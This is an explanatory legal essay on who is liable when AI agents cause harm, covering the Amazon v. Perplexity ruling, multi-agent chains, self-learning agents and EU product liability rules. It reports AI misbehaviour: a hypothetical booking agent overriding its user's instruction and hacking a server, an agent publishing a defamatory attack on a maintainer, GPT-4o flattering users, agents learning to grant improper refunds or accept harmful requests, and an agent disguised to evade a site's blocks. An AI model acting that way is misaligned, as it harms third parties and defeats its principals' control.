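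On March 9, 2026, a federal trial judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The judge reasoned that the users' permission was not enough because Amazon had refused permission. This followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit required a company that used Facebook through its members' accounts to have permission from both the members and Facebook. The Ninth Circuit put the injunction against Perplexity on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

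A three-judge panel vacated the injunction on August 4. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The panel read "whoever" to mean a person or an organization, and found that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy). The panel read "access" to mean entering a computer system. Amazon's servers communicated only with the user's browser. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions but never entered Amazon's computers, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed them.

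Amazon had argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for navigating the site, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). The panel did not think sending instructions amounted to entry. It distinguished the case from *Power Ventures*, where the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. It also applied the *rule of lenity*, under which courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity had committed computer fraud, users who asked the Assistant to shop for them might have been accomplices.

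The California law defines access more broadly, but the panel held that it also concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, so Amazon was unlikely to win on either claim. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the panel also considered Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak because it consisted partly of claims that the Assistant might not select the best product or price.

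On August 18, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case with a larger group of judges, according to Yona (2026) in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something it had told the Ninth Circuit, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The August ruling depends on what Perplexity's servers did, so the trial court could reach a different result if the evidence on that point changes.

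### What the ruling leaves open

The panel interpreted one word in two computer-access laws, based on an incomplete record. It wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and expressly left tort claims undecided. A company facing a negligence claim over its agent's conduct therefore can't defend itself by citing the ruling. The panel also did not decide whether a company might itself be accessing a website if it controls its agent more closely or if its servers contact the site directly.

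Websites can still enforce their terms of service. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ Labs, which collected public data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA, but the trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction. Contract claims may be easier to bring against users than against the company behind the agent, because the users have agreed to the terms. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not liable.

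Goldman also expects courts to examine closely how an agent's provider helps its users. He sees an "undefined and currently invisible line" beyond which the provider becomes the one who acts. His example is a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, the company behind software that bought up scarce concert tickets. RMG apparently also relayed its customers' purchase requests through its own internet addresses. Copyright courts have looked for a similar line. Under the *Aereo* decision, as internetcases describes it, a company that builds a system specifically to produce the infringing result can be responsible for it even though a customer pressed the button. Based on the panel's description of the Assistant, internetcases considers Perplexity closer to an ordinary server operator than to Aereo.

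The adapted test is who made the relevant decisions, which is fairly clear for Comet. The user decided to shop on Amazon, and Perplexity's servers generated the instructions for navigating the site. If one of those instructions had made the browser order fifty jackets instead of one, the sellers or the user could examine Perplexity's own work without attributing anyone else's act to it. Under the panel's focus on architecture, the answer could change if Perplexity moved the same browser into its data center. Its servers would then contact Amazon directly, and Perplexity might become the one that accesses the site, though nobody's decisions would have changed.

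### Whose errand the agent was running

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, makes a similar criticism. Companies increasingly run agents on their own servers, as OpenAI did with a ChatGPT agent with its own virtual computer, so a test based on the user's machine will soon fit few products. Wu would ask whose task the agent was performing. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out a user's task has the same permission to enter a website as the user does. The website could overcome the presumption by showing that a particular access served the purposes of the agent's provider, for instance if the provider used a customer's login for its own commercial project.

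This rests partly on *Oracle v. Rimini Street*. Rimini provided support to Oracle's customers and downloaded Oracle's materials for them with automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit found no violation of the California law, because the customers were entitled to the materials and Rimini had only used a forbidden method to get them. On the evidence so far, Wu thinks Perplexity would be protected too, even if it disguised the Assistant to get around Amazon's blocks, since it did so to finish its users' shopping.

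A website never sees the user's instruction, so it may struggle to prove that an agent departed from it. Wu answers that the website can examine the requests that reach its servers and get the rest of the evidence through disclosure in court. That would work for an agent that copies a thousand product pages when its user wanted a kettle, but less well for one that buys the kettle and picks the model that earns its provider a commission, because that purchase serves both the user and the provider.

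Wu writes that agency law divides responsibility between user and provider according to who was running whose errand. This test is better than the location of a server at identifying whose interests an access served, but it is an incomplete guide to liability for harm because an agent can do serious damage while faithfully pursuing its user's goal. The main example from IMDA's working group centers on such an agent.

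### A booking agent that breaks into a server

In IMDA's hypothetical, Alice's assistant hacked a cloud company to get the details it needed to book her a class. The assistant was running her errand, and nothing suggests that the system provider gained anything from the hack, so Wu's exception for a provider that pursues its own purposes would not apply. His presumption would not excuse the hack, since Alice had no right to break in and so could not authorize the assistant to do it. But if the hack were attributed to her because it was part of her errand, she would be responsible for an act she had tried to prevent by telling the assistant to ask before taking any high-impact step.

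The adapted test starts with what each party did.

| Party | Its own acts | Did another party direct them? |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained a model that can operate a browser, with guardrails that did not stop the hack | No, unless the system provider ordered that particular training |
| Tool provider | Supplied software that carried out every click the model selected | No. The system provider chose the tool but not how it worked |
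| System provider | Combined model and tool, sold the assistant to the public, and let it take risky steps without a technical barrier | No |
| Alice | Asked for the booking, shared the document and told the assistant to ask first | No. The answer would change if the provider had required her to share the document and prescribed how |

The test doesn't attribute one party's acts to another, so it mostly confirms that each party should answer for its own work. It does protect Alice, because she never gave an instruction to hack. Beyond that, the result depends on negligence law or a strict liability rule.

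#### The answer under negligence

The group in Singapore generally agreed that each party could foresee its carelessness harming the cloud company and the people whose documents leaked. The group was less certain that each party owed these victims a duty of care. One argument for a duty was that companies intend their agents to be used at scale, and people often expect the companies to fix security flaws after release. Some members also thought that a party with more control over an agent has a closer relationship with its potential victims. Control would then help determine whether a duty exists as well as what it requires.

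The group proposed judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user" because the provider had marketed the assistant to the general public, and she probably met that standard. The assistant's written reasoning also suggests that it noticed her instruction and overrode it, in which case a stronger instruction would have made no difference. An investigator could check this by rerunning the booking with a firmer instruction and counting how often the assistant still broke in.

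The developer and the system provider face more legal risk than the tool provider, whose software worked properly. Either company could easily have tested how the assistant behaves when a document it needs is locked, and a company that never did so would have to explain why. If both had tested the assistant thoroughly, the victims might recover nothing through a negligence claim.

If the cloud company had neglected its security, a court could reduce the damages it was awarded, and the people whose documents leaked might sue it. The group considered whether companies should have to take precautions specifically against agents, such as puzzles that only humans can easily solve. Members thought this might depend on whether the company knew that agents used its service and whether it wanted them to.

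#### The answer under strict liability

The group considered making a defined set of parties, such as the developer, the system provider and the deployer, strictly liable together, so that a victim could claim from any of them. Alternatively, one party could pay first and then recover the money from the others. Either approach would spare victims a technical dispute about fault. Victims might still have to prove a defect, but most courts would easily find one in an assistant that breaks into a server to book a class.

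Some members objected that strict liability has traditionally applied to dangerous activities or to products with a limited purpose, whereas the damage an agent can do has no obvious limit. Others worried that it would treat careful and careless companies alike, but a careful company would pay less often because its agents would break into fewer servers. Members also feared that users would become careless if they bore none of the loss, though this concern hardly applies to Alice.

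The group discussed compromises that would apply strict liability only to high-risk uses or consumer sales, cap the amount, or limit liability by the number of steps between the company and the victim. Alice bought a consumer product, so a rule limited to consumer sales could cover her case, but one limited to high-risk uses might not, since booking a class sounds harmless.

The EU's Product Liability Directive would do little for these victims because it does not cover companies' losses or purely financial losses, such as those from identity theft. Someone whose documents leaked might at most recover damages for medically recognized psychological harm.

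The Australian incident that Axios reported is similar, except that the agent allegedly attacked the booking system itself. A company that sells a booking agent plainly expects it to deal with booking systems, so a court might more readily find that the company owed the operators of those systems a duty of care. The customer whom the agent bumped from the class was wronged, but few people would sue over a missed class. If agents mostly cause losses of this size, private claims will give companies little reason to prevent them.

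### Agents that choose other agents

In Alice's case, the system provider had at least chosen the model and the browser tool in advance. An agent that hires other agents while it works can bring in companies that its builders had not considered.

In another invented case, a family in Germany goes away in January 2027 and asks its household assistant to keep the heating bill down. Company A sells the assistant under its own name. The assistant searches a public directory and hires an energy-saving agent from company B for three cents. B's agent requests the overnight low from company C's weather agent. C's agent returns "20", which C's documentation explains is in degrees Fahrenheit (about −7 °C). B's agent reads the number as Celsius and advises A's assistant to switch the heating off. The pipes freeze and burst, flooding the family's home and the apartment below.

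No one at any of these three companies knew that the other two were involved. If the agents kept a record of every handoff, an investigator could find the misread number in minutes, but deciding who should pay for the error would take longer.

#### Testing for direction or control

Each company contributed. A let its assistant hire strangers and act on their advice, B did not check units, and C left the unit out of its answers. The adapted test would attribute B's part to A only if A had directed it.

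Suppose A's assistant offered the three cents on condition that B's agent answer within two seconds. In form, this is conditioning, and it sets the timing. If A's engineers had written the two-second limit into the assistant, setting it would be A's act, and A would share responsibility for an answer that B's agent had no time to check. But if the model came up with the limit during the task, no human at A set the timing. There would then be no direction under the adapted test, because it counts only human and corporate acts.

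A court could close this gap by treating every condition an agent sets as its company's own. A would then be responsible for how B answered because A's assistant set a deadline in a three-cent transaction. Almost anyone whose agent buys a service from another agent would be responsible in the same way. Even then, A's responsibility would extend no further than B, because A's assistant set no condition for C's agent and had no information that it existed.

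The test can still apply to A's decision to let the assistant hire unknown agents. A could have restricted the assistant to agents A had tested, compared the advice with a second forecast, or required the family's approval before the assistant switched off the heating in winter. This claim, for careless selection and supervision, doesn't require showing that A controlled B or C.

#### Testing for component liability

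The Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturer of a product liable for damage from a defective *component* that was integrated into the product, or connected to it, within that manufacturer's control. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the product defective. Software can be a component, and so can a *related service*, which is a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The recitals give the example of traffic data for a navigation system.

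The family has a strong claim against A even without any of this. An assistant that turns off the heating during a hard frost is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. When courts assess whether a product is defective, they also have to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. The downstairs neighbors can claim too, since the directive protects people who never bought the product.

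The rule on components matters if A is insolvent and the family has to pursue B or C, and several things can then go wrong:

- A's assistant could have hired any of a dozen energy-saving agents. B can argue that its service was not one the assistant needed in order to function, though a court might treat B's agent as a software component in its own right.
- A's software made the connection, which suggests that it happened within A's control. If the family had added the directory to the assistant themselves, A could reply that it had only made the connection technically possible.
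- C can say that a temperature is information, not a product. The traffic-data example helps the family against a continuous weather feed but less against a single answer.
- C's agent also gave the correct temperature in the unit its documentation stated. A component has to be defective, and a mismatch between two components that each work as documented may not be a defect in either.

The family has the strongest case against B, because an agent that accepts 20 °C as the low for a January night in Germany lacks an obvious check. The case would have been much weaker if the number had been plausible in both units.

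#### Testing for joint enterprise

If the three companies formed a joint enterprise, the family could sue whichever one had money. The directory's standard terms might count as an agreement, and a court might accept saving energy as a common purpose. But the companies share no financial interest, since B and C each earn a fee per answer whatever happens to A. None of them has any say in how the others run their agents, let alone an equal say.

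The joint enterprise test would fit better if the three had founded the directory together, split its income and voted on its rules. Even then, a court might find that their enterprise covered only running the directory, not every job an agent found through it. Companies whose agents interact for two seconds are much more like a buyer and a seller than members of a joint enterprise.

The Singapore group's idea of limiting strict liability by the number of steps to the victim would avoid most of these arguments. With a limit of one step, the family could claim from A but not from B or C. This is a sensible result as long as A can pay, because A chose to let its assistant hire strangers and is the only company the family has dealt with.

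## Responsibility when the system keeps learning in use

Someone has to order a fine-tuning run or connect a tool, so an investigator can usually find out who made the change and when. But an agent that learns in use can change without anyone deciding to change it, for example because one customer left a good rating. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, defines an agent as *self-evolving* if its own observations, actions or feedback update something it will use again, such as its weights, notes or tools.

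### Who can see and undo the learning

What matters most for assigning responsibility is who can see what the agent has learned and who can reverse it.

| What changes | Who can see it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, which the developer updates centrally for everyone | The developer knows what went into the update. Others notice only different behavior | The developer, by restoring the previous version |
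| Memory that the software stores for one deployer or user | The system provider, and the deployer or user if the software shows them the notes | Anyone who can edit or delete the notes |
| Standing instructions or tools that the agent rewrites itself | Whoever runs the agent, if they look | The same party, if it kept the earlier versions |

Deleting a note may not be enough to repair an agent's memory, though memory looks like the easiest of these to fix. Suppose the marketplace's agent condensed its note about five-star refunds and twenty others into "be generous about late deliveries", then added that to its standing instructions. Deleting the original note would leave the instruction in place. The survey found little research on repairing material derived in this way, or on whether a repaired agent stays repaired once it starts learning again.

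A reviewer checking these steps one by one might not object to any of them, since the note was accurate and the summary was fair. Chen and colleagues argue that harmless information often becomes unsafe in this way, when an agent starts treating a record of one event as a rule for others.

### What happens to agents that learn

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents can go wrong through routine learning. One of their experiments closely resembles the refund case. A customer-service agent running on the model Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when the rate of unsafe answers jumped. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From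 then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

Ten queries are too few to detect a small change, so the agent may have started to drift before round 60. The experiment also doesn't show how often a real agent would drift like this.

In a larger test, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a set of past experiences, feedback on them, and a new request. None of the seven models did anything unsafe without the experiences, but with them, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. The researchers had deliberately written a misleading pattern into the experiences, so the 71.8% is evidence of how strongly memory can steer a model, not an estimate of how often agents pick up such memories in use.

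They also tested changes to the model, the agent's tools, and its workflow (the order in which its components run).

| What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent's memory of successful strategies | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| A workflow that software had optimized for coding | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |
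| Tools that agents wrote for one task and reused for another | Unsafe handling of the second task, average of eight models | Not measured | 65.5% |
| Tools that agents took from public code containing hidden malicious parts | Refusals to adopt the tool, best of six models | Not measured | 7.3% |

The optimized workflow generated three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one. Because the workflow looked harmless, a deployer who reviewed it before approving it would probably have missed this.

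In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build their memories only from harmless tasks. They tested seven models on three safety benchmarks without changing any weights. In all 21 comparisons, the agents carried out harmful requests more often after gaining experience. On a benchmark of web tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. When agents kept adding to their memories during use, the rate rose early and then leveled off, and no model returned to its starting level.

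GPT-4o's rate on the web tasks was 51% with the experiences and 38% when the researchers replaced them with extra instructions of the same length, so longer prompts were not the cause. The memories mostly described how to finish a task and gave no examples of when to refuse one. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

Shao and colleagues told the models to treat memories as references and decide independently, which lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. A system provider that left out this one-sentence instruction would find it hard to explain why. A provider that relied on it alone would also have a weak defense, because the agents still acted unsafely in about half the cases. Requiring staff approval for every refund after 30 days would work better, since it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

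The paper also makes it hard to call the refund agent's behavior unforeseeable, because it appeared in September 2025 and its opening illustration shows a service agent that learns to offer refunds nobody requested.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

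The model had learned partly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had added as a reward signal, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. But OpenAI trained, tested and released the update, so the learning was not automatic.

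The automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and went ahead. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

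Attribution is simple here because one company made all the changes that together caused the harm. Users gave the ratings of their own accord, since nobody made a benefit depend on them, but OpenAI is responsible for deciding to train on them. The testers' doubts would help someone suing for negligence, though a vague feeling about a model's tone gives little warning of any particular harm.

A claimant would still have to show that the updated model caused the loss. During the release and the withdrawal, some users had the new version while others had the old one, and the Sunday change created a third configuration. The date of a conversation might therefore not show which version produced it, and only OpenAI is likely to have a record of which version each user had.

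### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he closed a code contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, because the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved. The agent then published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

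The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The operator had set the agent up with OpenClaw on a virtual machine and told it to fix bugs in scientific software and write a blog about its work. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh quotes the operator's messages to the agent, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported that people were criticizing it, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator left it running for six days after the attack.

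It is unclear whether the agent had edited its own standing instructions, which OpenClaw keeps in a file called SOUL.md. The file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and the operator could not say when either had appeared. It also contained an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learned who it was, which The Decoder reports is part of OpenClaw's standard template. Many of the lines read like AI writing, and the agent could have picked up ideas from its time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But other lines contain very human mistakes ("Your a scientific programming God!"), and the operator had a reason to play down their own part.

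Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote several lines of the agent's instruction file and the agent added or changed others. He gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The 75% covers both an agent that had rewritten its instructions and one that hadn't. Dated copies of the file would have shown whether the agent had rewritten it.

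Whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines would make only a modest difference to the operator's responsibility. The operator either wrote them or let the agent rewrite its own instructions, publish without approval and run almost unsupervised, and either could support a negligence claim. The file required the agent to inform the user of any change, but relying on that is a poor substitute for checking the file.

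The answer matters more for whoever wrote OpenClaw's template, because inviting an agent to rewrite its instructions contributed to the harm only if the agent did so and the new lines made the attack more likely. Even then, the template's author did not direct the operator to keep the invitation, since the operator could have deleted it.

The companies whose models the agent used had little chance to notice its harmful behavior. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator rotated between models from several providers so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. Any provider could have blocked the operator from using its model, but the operator could then have switched to another.

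### Testing for control over time

The adapted test depends on who performed or directed the acts that shaped an agent. When an agent keeps learning, those acts continue as long as it runs, so the test needs four more specific questions.

| Question | GPT-4o update | Attack on the maintainer | Refund agent's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set what counts as success? | OpenAI, through its reward signals | The operator set the tasks. The combative lines came from the operator or the agent | The system provider, if it built the software to show the agent its ratings |
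| Who chose what the agent learned from? | OpenAI | The operator, who connected it to Moltbook and GitHub | The system provider chose to store conversations, and customers supplied them |
| Who could pause or undo the learning? | OpenAI | The operator | The system provider could delete the notes, and the marketplace could stop the agent from paying |
| Who knew of the drift, and when? | Some testers had doubts before release, and OpenAI knew within three days | The operator, at the latest when the agent reported the criticism | The marketplace could have seen late refunds in its accounts from June |

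The answers can change while the agent is running. Nobody could have noticed a pattern on June 1, but by July the marketplace had a month of accounts showing refunds outside its policy. A court that asked only once who controlled the agent that summer would miss this change. Yao likewise classifies stages of an interaction rather than entire incidents, so the attack on the maintainer can fall into one category when the operator delegates the work and another when the agent publishes.

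### Influencing a change and being able to stop it

Control over a system's learning could mean influence over it or the power to stop it, and different parties often hold the two. Hundreds of customers influenced the refund agent's notes, but none could delete one. Although the marketplace may have had no influence on the notes, it could have withdrawn the agent's permission to pay at any time.

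Influence alone is too broad a test because it would make everyone who ever rated a ChatGPT answer partly responsible for GPT-4o's flattery. The first two questions in the table narrow responsibility to those who decided what the system should learn from and what should count as success. Those decisions are acts, and under the adapted test they can be attributed to the party that made or directed them.

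The ability to stop an agent is also too broad a basis for responsibility on its own. A company that rents out servers can switch off any agent running on them, but it may know nothing about what the agent does. Tort law doesn't generally make people pay for harm they merely failed to prevent, though there are exceptions, such as for those who created the danger or took charge of its source. It would therefore make sense to hold a party responsible for failing to stop an agent only if it started the learning or put the agent to work, and only from the time it knew or should have known of the problem.

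On this view, the system provider is responsible from the start for letting an agent with access to money learn from customer ratings without a safeguard. The case against the marketplace gets stronger over the summer. The marketplace had little chance to prevent a late refund on June 2, but by the time of another on August 20, it had failed for weeks to check its accounts or act on them. Ignoring the agent would not protect the marketplace, because "should have known" covers a company that never looks.

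In the maintainer's case, the operator's position is weakest for the six days after the post was published. By then the operator knew what the agent had done and was the one person who could easily have shut it down. Those facts would support a claim for any further harm in those days, but Shambaugh would need evidence about the period before publication to recover damages for the original post.

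### The EU directive's rules on learning

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court would decide whether the product was defective and whether the manufacturer still had control over it, which includes the ability to supply updates. The court would mostly not need to decide who influenced the learning.

1. *Was the product unsafe?* The court has to take into account the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the directive's formal title, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable when that behavior causes harm.
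2. *As of what date?* The court normally judges safety as of the day the product went on the market. If the manufacturer kept control after that, the relevant date is when the product left its control. A later and better version does not by itself prove that an earlier one was defective.
3. *Did the defect arise later?* That is normally a defense, but not if the cause was, for example, software or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The recitals expressly include machine-learning algorithms.
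4. *Could anyone have discovered the defect?* If not, the manufacturer has the defense for undiscoverable defects, known as the *development-risk defense*.

The directive's wording on the last point is ambiguous. It refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or" during the period of control, so a manufacturer might try to choose the earlier date. The matching recital mentions only the period of control, which supports the stricter reading.

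Under the missing-update exception, a manufacturer loses its defense if it could have supplied a necessary safety update and didn't. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, according to its recitals, but the exception gives manufacturers a strong reason to do so. The exception doesn't apply if the owner failed to install an update that the manufacturer had supplied, and a court may reduce the owner's compensation if the owner was careless.

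Article 18 of the European Union's directive lets member countries differ on the development-risk defense. A country that already holds manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects can keep that rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg had such a rule for all products under the old directive. A country can also introduce a new rule of this kind, but only for specific categories of products, and the rule must be proportionate and serve a public interest. The country must notify the Commission and then wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. A country could conceivably use this procedure for AI agents that learn.

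### A hosted agent and a local one

In an invented case, a company sells an assistant that organizes family files. The hosted version runs on the company's servers. The local version has open weights, and a family pays once to download it and run it at home. Both versions save notes about what users praised.

| Date | What happens | Hosted version | Local version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Sales begin | The company has control | The company has control, since it also offers updates |
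| 1 October 2027 | The company permanently closes its update service for the local version | It still has control | Its control arguably ends |
| 10 March 2028 | Researchers discover that praise for freeing up space can lead such assistants to delete original pictures | The discovery counts against the company | The discovery comes too late to count |
| 20 May 2028 | The family praises the assistant for freeing up space, and it saves a note | The assistant learns within the company's control | The assistant learns outside the company's control |
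| 3 August 2028 | The assistant deletes the family's pictures | The company has almost no defense based on timing | The company has two possible defenses |

For the hosted version, the company cannot argue that the defect arose only in May 2028, because it controlled the software. It also cannot claim that the defect was undiscoverable, because researchers had described it in March and the company had almost five months to respond.

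For the local version, the company would first argue that the assistant was safe when sold and became defective in May. The family could convincingly reply that the defect was the assistant's ability to learn to delete pictures without asking, which it had from the first day. The recital on unexpected behavior supports the family, so the company's defense will probably fail unless someone altered the assistant after the sale.

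The development-risk defense is more promising for the company because the court would consider only knowledge up to October 2027. The company still has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect by then. Shao and colleagues had shown in 2025 that praise can mislead an agent with a memory, and a few hundred simulated rounds of praise might have revealed the deletions. The company is liable for both versions if such a test would have revealed them, or if the country has removed the defense. Otherwise, it is liable only for the hosted version.

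The outcomes differ more clearly when the only problem is a missing update. Suppose the local assistant was safe until criminals found a new way to attack it in 2028. The company would lose the later-defect defense for the hosted version if it failed to fix the weakness, but for the local version it could argue that it was no longer able to supply a fix.

That argument depends on whether closing the update service ended the company's control. The company still has its engineers and could still post a new version on its website. If courts treat this as an ability to supply updates, the local version may stay within the company's control for as long as the company exists. The recitals don't settle the point, but their treatment of updates that an owner fails to install suggests that offering an update for download can count as supplying it.

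If volunteers had released the local assistant for free, the family could probably bring only a negligence claim under national law, because the directive excludes non-commercial open-source software.

Learning can also affect the deadline for a claim. The directive's ten-year limit would normally run out on 1 February 2037. But under the recitals, continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification, and the product then counts as newly supplied when the modification happens. If the note of 20 May 2028 substantially modified the agent, the deadline would move to May 2038. An agent sold before the directive applied could likewise come under it if learning substantially modified the agent afterward.

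A court could date such a modification if one saved note caused it, as in the experiment where a single refund changed the agent's behavior. Gradual changes to the weights are harder to date. When Shao and colleagues let two models train themselves for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually, with no obvious step at which either became a different product.

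## Dividing the loss among several responsible parties

When several parties are responsible for the same harm, a court can make one of them pay for everything because it controlled the others, or it can divide the loss. If it divides the loss, someone has to cover the share of any party that can't pay, as could easily be the case with a small contractor that did the fine-tuning.

### One loss under different rules

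In a hypothetical case, a landlord buys an AI agent from its developer to run the heating in an apartment block. A contractor fine-tunes the model to save energy, and a tenant tells the agent that the block will be empty over the holidays. The agent turns off the heating, the pipes burst, and the water does $100,000 of damage to the house next door. A jury assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the contractor (the modifier), 40% to the landlord (the deployer) and 10% to the tenant (the user), but the contractor is insolvent.

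Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share. The neighbors collect $70,000 ($20,000, $40,000 and $10,000) but do not recover the contractor's $30,000.

Under *joint and several liability*, the neighbors can demand the whole $100,000 from any one defendant. A defendant that pays more than its share can then claim *contribution* from the others. The contractor has nothing to contribute, so a court would typically reallocate its share pro rata, meaning in proportion to the fault of those who can pay. They have 70% of the fault between them, so the developer's final share is

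$$\frac{20}{70} \times \$100{,}000 \approx \$28{,}600.$$

The landlord bears about $57,100 and the tenant about $14,300. If the contractor had money, both rules would lead to the same final division. The rules differ in who has to pursue the contractor and who bears the loss if it can't pay.

Attributing one party's conduct to another changes their shares of the loss. Suppose the landlord had dictated exactly how the contractor should train the model. Under the adapted test, the landlord would be liable for the contractor's 30% as well as its own 40%, and the neighbors would recover everything even under several liability. If a court treated the landlord as controlling the whole agent, the landlord would owe the full $100,000.

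The results look very different if the landlord is the insolvent party and the contractor can pay.

| Rule | Neighbors recover if the contractor is insolvent | Neighbors recover if the landlord is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $70,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Several liability, but the landlord also answers for the contractor's share | $100,000 | $60,000 |
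| The landlord alone answers for everything | $100,000 | $0 |

Making one party pay for everything means the neighbors don't have to argue about percentages of fault, but they get nothing if that party has no money. It also gives the developer little reason to correct its own mistakes. Joint and several liability protects the neighbors best, but it exposes the tenant to a $100,000 claim for 10% of the fault.

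### How US states differ

Many American states have compromised. In a study of how mock jurors assign fault, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe rules that make a defendant jointly and severally liable only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, most commonly 50% or 51%. With a 51% threshold, no one in the heating case is liable for the whole loss, and the neighbors recover $70,000. Jurors could easily disagree by 11 points about the same evidence. If the jury had put the landlord at 51% instead of 40%, and the contractor at 19%, the landlord could owe the full $100,000. After contributions from the developer and the tenant, it would bear $70,000 instead of $40,000.

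Attributing one party's fault to another can also push a defendant over a liability threshold. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two and held the employer jointly and severally liable because the total, 64%, exceeded the state's 60% threshold. Similarly, a landlord responsible for 70% of the fault could owe the neighbors all of their damages. But a contractor is not an employee, so the neighbors would first have to show that the landlord controlled the contractor's work closely enough to be responsible for its fault.

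Most states that reallocate an insolvent party's share divide it among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California court refused to split such a share equally, so defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault bore 20% and 80% of the loss. Nguyen and colleagues found equal splitting only where liability itself depends on the number of defendants, as under one Texas statute. With equal splitting, the tenant would pay $33,300 instead of $14,300.

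The rules on a victim's own fault matter just as much. Suppose the tenant had suffered the $100,000 loss. Under *comparative negligence*, the tenant's 10% share of the fault would reduce the claim to $90,000. In *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), a driver who was partly at fault had to absorb part of an insolvent defendant's share. A court that follows that case would reduce the tenant's claim further, to about $85,700. Under *contributory negligence*, which bars recovery by any victim who was at fault at all, the tenant would recover nothing.

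Few of these rules mention AI. One exception is Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, which in some discrimination cases divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

### Contribution and recourse in the European Union

Article 12 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive adopts joint and several liability with no threshold. If the neighbors were a family in the EU, they could claim the whole repair bill from the developer if it was liable for the damage, or from the contractor if it was liable and its fine-tuning had made it a manufacturer. The jury's percentages wouldn't affect the claim, because the directive doesn't require fault. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability, so the landlord's carelessness wouldn't lower what the family recovers from the developer, though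 the family's own carelessness could.

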